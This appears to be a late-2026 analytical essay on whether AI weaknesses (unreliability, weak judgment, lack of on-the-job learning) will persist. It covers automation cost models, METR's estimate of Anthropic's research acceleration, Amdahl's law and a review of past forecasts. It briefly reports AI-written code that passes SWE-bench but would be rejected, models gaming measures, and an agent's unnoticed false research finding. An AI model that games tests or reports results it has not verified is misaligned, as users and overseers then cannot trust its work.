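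Companies can also give AI only the easier cases. Suppose 60% of the $500 cases are routine, with an AI error rate of 1%, and the other 40% are unusual, with an error rate of 10%. Using AI for all of them would cost $24 a case, more than the $20 for a person. Using AI only for the routine cases and people for the rest lowers the average to $11.60, with no improvement in the model. But this requires telling the two kinds apart beforehand, which would be hard for the tax questions on which GPT-5.5 Pro failed almost at random.

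Redesigning the work can reduce the damage each error does, even if errors remain as common. An airline might let its AI grant refunds of up to $50 and send larger claims to staff. If a wrong refund then costs $50 instead of $500, unchecked AI saves money on those claims up to an error rate of 38%. Holding payments for a day or having an agent work on a copy of a database also gives people time to undo mistakes. In the experiment that GPT-6 Astra misread, a simple alarm for empty answers would have exposed the problem before anyone wrote up the results.

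*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), by the economists Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues, studies a larger kind of redesign, in which AI does several steps in a row. People then no longer have to check and pass on the work after each step. A company may benefit from giving AI a step that a person would do better, because this keeps the chain unbroken. A small improvement in AI may then lead the company to automate several neighboring steps at once. But an early mistake could pass through the whole chain before anyone sees it.

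Insurance helps when errors are rare but too expensive for a single company to bear. An AI that makes a $50,000 mistake in 0.02% of cases costs an average of $10 a case in errors, which is low enough to compete with an employee who costs $20 a case. But a small firm with 1,000 cases a year would have an 18% chance of at least one such loss each year. If an insurer covered the losses for $14 a case, the firm would pay $15 a case in all, including $1 to run the AI, and would no longer risk going bankrupt over one error.

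An insurer needs to know an AI system's error rate to set a premium, and showing that the rate is below 0.02% takes about 15,000 cases in a row without a mistake. Insurers also rely on their customers' losses coming at different times, but a faulty update to a popular model could make thousands of companies file claims in the same week.

All these methods cost money, and some keep people employed as checkers or specialists. They still weaken the argument that jobs will last as long as the weaknesses do, because a company that uses them may need far fewer people even if the models never improve.

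### What forecasts of professional automation leave open

A forecast of automation can give a date without specifying how much error it allows. For example, a survey might ask when AI will outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The word "every" makes the date later. If there were 100 such occupations and each had a 99% chance of meeting the standard by a certain year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would meet it by then would be only 37%. Real occupations aren't independent, because the same models would do much of the work, but the date still depends on the slowest one. AI could outperform most kinds of professionals many years before it outperforms all of them.

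The milestone compares AI with people, so it doesn't fix an error rate either. A forecaster who imagines both doing the same set of tasks might count AI as better if its average work was better, even if it occasionally made a disastrous mistake that no good professional would make. One who imagines a full year on the job would also expect AI to remember instructions, notice its own errors and avoid disasters, which requires much more reliability than today's agents have. The two forecasters could therefore name the same year while disagreeing about how dependable AI will be by then.

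Employers also have little reason to wait for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals. In the cost model, an AI that makes more mistakes than an average clerk can still replace the clerk because it does the work for a twentieth of the price. Companies could therefore automate most office work long before AI outperforms nine in ten professionals, so the date of that milestone is a poor guide to when they will.

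## Whether AI research can be automated while the weaknesses remain

AI research is a special case because it is how AI's weaknesses get fixed. If AI can speed up this research while still hallucinating and failing at long tasks, it may help fix those faults, and how long they have already lasted would be weaker evidence that they will continue.

Gott's rule gives a rough idea of how much less. If research now goes twice as fast, a weakness's fifth year includes two years' worth of work at the old pace, and its chance of surviving that year falls from 80% to 67%. At ten times the old speed, it would be 29%. These figures assume that the extra research helps with the weakness in question. If AI mainly speeds up work that a machine can check, poor judgment could last about as long as before.

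### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel used to expect slow automation because models don't learn on the job. He changed his mind in November 2026, and now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months.

His argument starts from mathematics, where models went from adding unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He thinks they did it mostly through persistence and an unusual ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields. He accepts Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions, but notes that it solved the prize problem without that ability.

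Patel then argues that this kind of skill is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to them. AI companies want better models, and they can use a training method that works even if nobody knows why. According to Patel, the past 15 years of progress in deep learning needed little new theory.

AI research also has many quick checks. A developer who changes how a model learns to predict text can measure the model's errors on text it was not trained on. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests other checks, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves, which would still apply if developers switched to a different kind of AI.

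His main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already seen the value of its main component, attention. AI agents that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner. But this is easier to say in hindsight, because an agent in 2015 would have had to pick attention out of many other promising ideas or have enough computing power to try them all.

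The last step in Patel's argument is that progress in one area spreads to others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same training helped with other tasks. His argument therefore doesn't require AI to be good at most jobs before it can automate AI research. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and so to produce systems that can do the remaining jobs.

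### When errors are cheap to discard

Unreliable agents can do this research only if their failures waste few resources. Suppose they propose 1,000 changes to a training method, ten of which help. Every good change passes a small test run, but so do 5% of the useless ones, by chance. About 60 changes pass, of which only one in six helps. Testing the 60 again leaves about 12, and a third round leaves the ten good changes and almost nothing else. The company finds every improvement in fewer than 1,100 test runs, even though 99% of the agents' proposals were useless.

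Repeating the test removes only the errors that vary from run to run. If 20 of the useless changes pass because of a flaw in the test, they will pass every time, and two thirds of the final list will be useless.

Errors also become expensive when an idea moves from a small test to training a full-sized model. If a company puts ten changes into one large training run and each has an independent 5% chance of spoiling it, the run succeeds only about 60% of the time. Researchers can discard only the mistakes they notice, and some, like GPT-6 Astra's false finding in Epoch AI's October tests, are easy to miss.

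### Choosing what to measure

Patel quotes an objection from Cindy Wu, who thinks he skips the hardest part. Before anyone can improve a score, someone has to define it and supply the data and practice tasks that make it meaningful. Wu thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game.

Patel replies that good measures already exist, and that AI can improve the data too. He paid for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, work that takes no expertise outside machine learning.

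That is a good answer for pretraining, where errors on unseen text provide a ready-made measure. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, which needs separate practice tasks and rewards for each skill. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) writes that most of the practice tasks AI companies buy are of remarkably low quality. He adds that leading companies still profit from using them and that many of the faults look fixable.

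In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, AI models had to design evaluations, which is almost exactly the work Cindy Wu describes. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. That could mean the designs needed an afternoon of repairs or that they had no merit at all, and a weakness of the first kind would probably end much sooner. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task where the results can't be checked quickly.

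Even a well-established test can be a poor guide to what researchers want. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. A company that trained its agents on such a test alone would reward them for a lot of work that its own engineers would turn down.

### Engineering and ideas

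Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, agrees with Patel about much of the near future. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI across many chips, because training speed and cost per answer are easy to measure. He also thinks AI could automate some pretraining research in two to three years, at least the choice of data and network design for today's kind of model.

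But Lambert doesn't think this will make models dramatically different. He suspects that many top researchers expect AI to surpass them because they see how fast it is improving at engineering. As engineering gets easier, good ideas become the scarce part of research.

If Lambert is right, AI may help with some weaknesses much more than others. Agents could become more dependable on long tasks through thousands of small improvements to training, which he expects AI to do well, but lasting learning on the job may require a new idea. Patel would answer that the transformer was also a new idea and that a thorough search could have found it.

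Ord's objection that there is more to mathematics than proof also applies to AI research. Mathematicians decide which questions matter and which concepts to use, and AI researchers decide what would make a model better. Patel is probably right that AI companies need less theory than mathematicians do. But a computer-checked proof settles the question it addresses, while a lower error rate on unseen text doesn't show whether a model gives better advice or detects its own mistakes.

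### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure what AI is already doing for research at one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

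In a November 5 report, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence comes from an internal version of Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests. Progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

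The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, in which case some of Anthropic's speedup is an illusion. Another is that its competitors tune their models more closely to the tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump in early 2026 followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more plausible.

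METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check these last conclusions properly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. According to Mowshowitz, the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are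 sure how to combine it.

The estimate is still worth taking seriously, partly because METR's team had not expected a large acceleration and so was not just confirming its own forecast. Anthropic's private estimate was also similar, though this is only partly independent support because METR relied on Anthropic's data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible.

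The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers prioritize both fields, and results in them are easy to check. The paper found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without outside tools, but there was too little earlier data to rule one out.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

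If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that a model's ability depends on how much compute developers use to train it and how efficient their methods are. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If compute used to contribute half as much as methods, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

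Improving methods takes both researchers' labor *L* and computing power for experiments *C*. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of improvement ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

If *C* grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the necessary speedup at about ten, as if every researcher could do ten days' work in one. Informal reports from Anthropic staff suggest a factor of about 12.

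The result depends heavily on the formula. If labor mattered three times as much as computing power, tripling the rate of improvement would take only 4.3 times the labor. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged it very unlikely that AI helped even as much as having employees do everything four times as fast. Models have improved since then, but a rise from less than a fourfold speedup to a tenfold one in about six months would be remarkable.

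Increased code output doesn't by itself show whether AI research can be automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that the increase plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive.

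### Comparing one model with another

A controlled experiment would be better evidence than staff reports, but researchers now struggle to run one. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025. It began a larger experiment that August, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who refused probably gained the most from it. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

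METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In this pilot, published on November 30, METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

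Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, so this is a large gain in a short time. The gain doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task was also ideal for AI, since the participants could measure their success by timing the program. METR would need to repeat the experiment on a task such as choosing a research direction to find out whether judgment improved as much.

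### Amdahl's law

The formula for how far a bottleneck limits a whole process carries the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer scientist who made the point about computers in 1967. If a share *f* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Suppose 10% of AI research stays at human speed. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. That rises to 9.2 times if AI does the rest a hundred times as fast, and it can never exceed ten times, however fast AI gets.

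The law can also be used to work backwards from an overall speedup. If Anthropic's researchers really work ten times as fast, at most 10% of their work can still take as long as it used to. Patel cites the company's figure that by August 2026 Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February. If that 26% took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast overall. To reach ten, the remaining 74% would also have to go 7.4 times as fast. This is possible, since AI assists with work it doesn't lead, but AI would already have to help with almost everything researchers do.

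Amdahl's law assumes the mix of work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. A researcher could run a hundred cheap experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. Cotra's formula allows for this substitution, so it sets no upper limit on the speedup. The table compares the two when half of the work is waiting for experiments.

| Speed of researchers' own work | Overall speed by Amdahl's law | Overall speed by Cotra's formula |
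|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |

A forecast depends more on the choice between these formulas than on whether agents work ten or a hundred times as fast as people.

### Judgment, compute or reliability

Computing power is one possible bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which rules out the view that more labor makes little difference. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow progress later. Some improvements may appear only in very large models, so small experiments would not reveal them. However, a shortage would slow human researchers as well as AI, so it would limit the speed of research without giving companies a reason to keep people doing it.

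Judgment is a better reason to keep human researchers. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says that models' weak judgment and inability to check themselves well enough hold back research and engineering. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times as productive. Schulman expects each new model to fix some weaknesses and people to find others after about a month of use. METR's results on designing evaluations, which come from people who do that job, support his view.

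Judgment also takes up a larger share of a project's time as AI speeds up everything else. If a project takes 100 hours, ten of them spent on judgment, and AI does the other 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 hours and judgment makes up more than half of it. Companies then have much more reason to improve AI's judgment, as the theory of reverse salients predicts, but they still need a way to train it.

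Reliability affects the speed of research less directly, through the time people spend checking. Tests and retries can make up for an agent's mistakes where checking is easy, but elsewhere someone has to read the work. Suppose an agent instantly does an experiment that would take a person ten hours, and a person then needs an hour to check it. Research of this kind can go at most ten times as fast. If the agent could reliably pick out the one experiment in ten that needed checking, the limit would rise to a hundred times. Because agents are poor at telling their successes from their failures, checking could be the 10% of the work that limits the overall speedup under Amdahl's law, even when most of what agents produce is correct.

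On present evidence, none of the three weaknesses prevents a twofold speedup on well-specified tasks. After that, AI's weak judgment, including about whether work is correct, seems the most likely of the three to keep people in AI research.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters disagree partly because they predict different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

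The group has quickly moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave the group's earliest forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an even chance before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

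They calculate from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. But METR's range is wide. If progress were really 1.3 times as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would be making it only 1.24 times as fast, and at the top of the range, 2.6 times as fast.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
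| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Lambert | AI automates some pretraining research | In two to three years |
| Kwa (February 2026) | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% |

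In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on until AI surpasses every human expert. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed how likely this is in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects current limitations, such as models needing far more data than people do, to "melt away" soon afterward as progress speeds up.

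Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep the process going. With roughly fixed amounts of computing power and real-world data, AI would have to keep finding more efficient ways to use them, through many tenfold improvements. He thinks there is too little evidence to give this a high probability, and his median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

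The time needed for future progress depends heavily on this disagreement. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, ten years' worth takes about one year. If each takes 20% less time, ten years' worth takes about two and a quarter years, and if the pace stays constant, it takes five. If new ideas become harder to find and each year's worth takes 10% longer than the last, it takes about eight. METR's estimate of the current pace is compatible with all four scenarios.

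Davidson therefore treats the METR report as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. Without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. If progress on a particular weakness sped up by the same factor, a 12% chance of a fix within a year at the ordinary pace would rise to between 23% and 32%.

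## How earlier forecasts about AI weaknesses turned out

It is too early to score the forecasts of automated AI research in 2027. But in 2025 and early 2026, forecasters also made predictions about AI's weaknesses with specific dates, and the outcomes of many were known by December 2026.

### AISI's list of limitations

On October 23, 2025, AISI published a summary of *Understanding AI Trajectories*, a report by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues on what experts thought was keeping AI from automating most cognitive labor. The report is based on interviews, a workshop and a literature review. It names eight limitations, and the summary describes six of them, with signs that would show progress on each. Most of the experts thought that scaling up language models could be enough to reach human-level AI, so they had not dismissed the technology. The list was written before the outcomes were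 known, so it includes weaknesses that developers have since reduced, which today's lists tend to leave out.

The first limitation, poor performance on work whose results are hard to check, has lasted. AISI suggested that winning an essay prize, or another competition without automatic grading, would be a sign of progress. In METR's tests of November 2026, models still did badly on judgment tasks. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by this result.

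AI performance on long tasks changed much more. AISI wrote that people still had the advantage on tasks of more than a few hours. METR had estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes that August. It estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 the following February, then lowered the figure to about 12 hours in March after correcting a modeling error.

AISI also thought agents struggled in messy surroundings, with people, obstacles and competing priorities to deal with. One of its examples was an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine and didn't make a profit. Agents have improved since then. The agent in the Google study that Mollick describes was useful to real teams, despite some social blunders. The best success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index has risen sixfold, but the index leaves out projects that involve dealing with the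 client, which are probably among the messiest.

On reliability, AISI worried that models hallucinate and often sound confident when they are wrong. Artificial Analysis's tests show that some models now hallucinate less, but the Princeton study found little progress in agents' ability to recognize their own failures. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) reported that business leaders still consistently named reliability as a major barrier to using AI, often ahead of cost. It summarized earlier surveys, so the newest models may be more reliable than this suggests.

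The fifth limitation was adaptability, or learning on the job. AISI said a leading sign of progress would be models that adjust their own internal settings moving from laboratory demonstrations into real use. Developers have released no widely used model that does this, and in November 2026 Patel still said that models lack basic learning.

AISI's last item, original insight, has changed the most. Most of the experts agreed that AI's failure to produce original insights of scientific value was a major shortcoming. Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem. AISI was thinking partly of agents that wrote scientific papers and mostly recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses. The mathematical results don't show that agents have stopped doing this, because people chose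 the problems.

AI therefore improved most at long tasks and original insight, and the clearest gains in both came in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Much of what remains of the other weaknesses on the list may persist because it is hard to train models on work that is hard to check.

### Month-long tasks by 2030

The only date in AISI's summary is extrapolated. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time kept doubling about every seven months, it would reach one month by 2030.

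A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. From February 2026, AI would reach that length in spring 2028 at AISI's pace, and in spring 2027 at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the low end of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, AI would reach it in January 2029 at the slower pace. The forecast "by 2030" will probably prove correct, but an employer who planned for 2030 itself was probably about two or three years too late.

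AISI relied on the average pace since 2019, although faster growth was already visible two months before it published. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and about 210 days historically.

Month-long tasks may also be a smaller advance over shorter ones than they sound. Cotra points out that people routinely divide a month-long project into parts, which they can rarely do with a one-hour debugging job. If agents could dependably do 80-hour tasks, some of them could manage a large project while others did the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task. To the extent that it works, agents could complete long projects before any single agent can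 do a months-long task alone.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

Cotra withdrew this forecast on March 5. METR had 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four every time. With ten months of progress still to come, Cotra no longer thought that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

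Cotra's original forecast was wrong mainly because of the trend it used. Cotra started from a horizon of about five hours and assumed, as a rule of thumb, that it would double twice a year, then raised the result slightly in case progress had sped up. More recent trends would have given much higher figures.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year, from five hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
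| Rule of thumb | 6 months | 20 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra also left out more than a month of growth by counting from January instead of November 24, when the model with the five-hour horizon came out.

The outcome is uncertain because METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by December 31 at the old pace and about 96 hours at the recent one. The January forecast was probably too low, and the March forecast will be about right only if the recent pace lasts all year.

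Cotra did better with a forecast that relied on a weakness. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In March, Cotra explained that this would take surprising progress in research judgment and creativity. With less than a month left in 2026, companies still depend on their researchers.

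### Patel and learning on the job

In November 2026, Patel said he had spent the past year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He had therefore expected broad automation to take a long time.

Patel still holds the first part of this view. He says models are worse than people at almost everything, and that it is "totally wrong" to conclude that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He also notes that information technology is only about 1% of the economy, and well-defined coding tasks are a small part of that. AISI's experts had the same concern about learning on the job, and little has changed since.

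Patel no longer expects a long delay. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, because faster AI research could supply the missing ability. His 2025 forecast could still turn out to be right, since AI has not yet automated most work.

### A pessimistic forecast from March 2025

*A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from March 2025, based its forecast more heavily on AI's weaknesses. It predicted that reinforcement learning would not meaningfully help models outside fields where answers are easy to check. It also argued that models were no better than GPT-3.5 at staying on course through long, complex tasks, and that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or selective.

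The first prediction has held up fairly well, given METR's results on judgment tasks. The claim about long tasks looks much worse. Time horizons grew about twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model when the post appeared, and Opus 4.6 a year later. Mathematicians have also confirmed real discoveries by AI, although mainly in mathematics.

*A Bear Case* was too optimistic about one test. It mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but it took until September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra to nearly complete the hardest tier, which Epoch AI had added in July 2025. The post also predicted that longer reasoning would not lead to AI solving mathematics in general. That may prove right, since most of the significant Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test are still open. But the post said that if AI did solve mathematics, its other predictions might no longer hold, and a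 Millennium Prize solution is a large step in that direction.

### Agents in the workforce

Company leaders made the opposite mistake and expected too much of AI. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), a January column, counts three of their predictions for 2025 as wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought fully autonomous AIs would enter the workforce, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI would be writing 90% of software code by the end of the year, and Elon Musk thought chatbots would become smarter than people.

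Musk's claim is too vague to score, since chatbots already knew more than any person and still couldn't do many simple jobs. Amodei's forecast was clearly wrong for software as a whole. Whether Altman's was right depends on what "autonomous" means. Companies were using agents by the end of 2025, but people still supervised most of them closely, according to the February 2026 study that Arachne cites.

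These claims were part of a wider wave of optimism. According to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, OpenAI's first reasoning models led many people to expect transformative AI soon, but in the second half of 2025 people came to expect it even later than they had before those models came out. Wiblin recorded this account on January 29, 2026. Opus 4.6 came out in early February, and by March Cotra's January forecast already looked too cautious.

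In an earlier forecast that described the world year by year up to 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo foresaw one way around the weaknesses of a single model. He says in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that his entry for 2022 introduced "bureaucracies", his name for what is now called agent scaffolding. AutoGPT, an early attempt to turn a language model into an agent, appeared in 2023 but was unreliable, and dependable agents took years longer.

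### The coding milestones in *AI 2027*

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, the best score on the programming test SWE-bench was about 64%. In the scenario, it reached 85% by the end of August. A commenter pointed out in August that the real figure was 75%, so models had gained about 11 of the 21 points the scenario required.

Time horizons were further behind the forecast. In one version of it, each doubling took less time than the last. Another commenter read that version's curve as giving a four-hour horizon, at an 80% success rate, at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes that August, and even Opus 4.6's was only a little over an hour.

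By November 2026, the scenario looked too slow on a more important measure, how much AI speeds up AI research. The speedup at Anthropic seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario, which Lifland and colleagues had not expected. That lead is uncertain, though, and METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how soon agents will be dependable in other work.

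### A slow scenario and a fast one

Someone who isn't sure whether a weakness will last can describe both futures and list the signs that would tell them apart, as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* did in early 2025.

In the slow scenario, AI helps only with neat, self-contained problems, and people are still waiting for useful agents well past 2030. AI speeds up the researchers looking for new breakthroughs "by only a factor of two", and by 2035 it has had no earth-shaking effect. METR estimates that overall progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, and Cotra's calculation suggests that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If those estimates are right, AI has already sped up researchers more than the slow scenario allowed over a decade.

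The fast scenario includes an awkward period in which AI is far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding but still limited at work such as setting research agendas. This describes December 2026 quite well. The scenario's other signs are mixed. Agents can now work on tasks that take people many hours, and reasoning models have kept improving. But developers have not made a breakthrough in continuous learning, and they have had much less success with tasks that lack clear right answers. According to the post, nearly all of its signs should show major progress in 2026 if AI that can replace people in more than 95% of economic activity is only a few years away. By that standard, the fast scenario is only partly on course.

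### Test scores and practical use

Forecasts of test results are much easier to score than forecasts of practical use, but these examples don't show that they were more accurate. The *AI 2027* curve for 80% horizons was at least three times too high at the end of 2025, while Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was too low by a factor of about 1.5 to 4. When horizons double every few months, errors of this size are equivalent to less than a year. ryan_greenblatt thought there were fairly good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 fell far short, but Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

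Some forecasts of practical use were too high and others too low. The company leaders expected too much of unsupervised agents, while AI turned out to be more useful in research than the slow scenario had described. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have sales of about $17 billion a year by the end of 2025. The figure was about $30 billion, even though Cotra had overestimated progress on most benchmarks.

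One explanation is that customers will pay for AI that makes mistakes if they can check its work. Unreliability delays the adoption of agents that work alone much more. A forecast that groups both under "adoption" could therefore be too low for AI whose work is checked and too high for agents that work alone.

These are only about ten forecasts, included because people remember them or wrote about them. Forecasters are more likely to revisit a prediction that went strikingly wrong, as Cotra did, than one that was roughly right. The outcomes of many of these predictions also depend on the same few models. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 six months later, Cotra's January forecast might have looked sensible and *A Bear Case* much stronger. Some forecasts were too fast and others too slow, but this doesn't show that forecasters are unbiased on average.

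### Misjudging a weakness or its importance

Forecasters in this group often correctly predicted that a weakness would last but misjudged what it would prevent. *A Bear Case* was largely right that training would work best where answers are easy to check, but it underestimated how much original mathematics AI could do within that limit. Patel thinks he made a similar mistake about learning on the job. The company leaders seem to have made the opposite mistake, underestimating how much unreliability would hold back unsupervised agents.

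Overcoming a weakness can also matter less than people expect. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gave ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as examples of unfamiliar problems on which models were still well below expert level. By November, GPT-6 models had scored over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and on FrontierMath's hardest tier. That same month, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own work met the standard for an employee. Someone who had predicted the scores perfectly but treated those two tests as the main barrier to automating research jobs would still have been wrong about the barrier.

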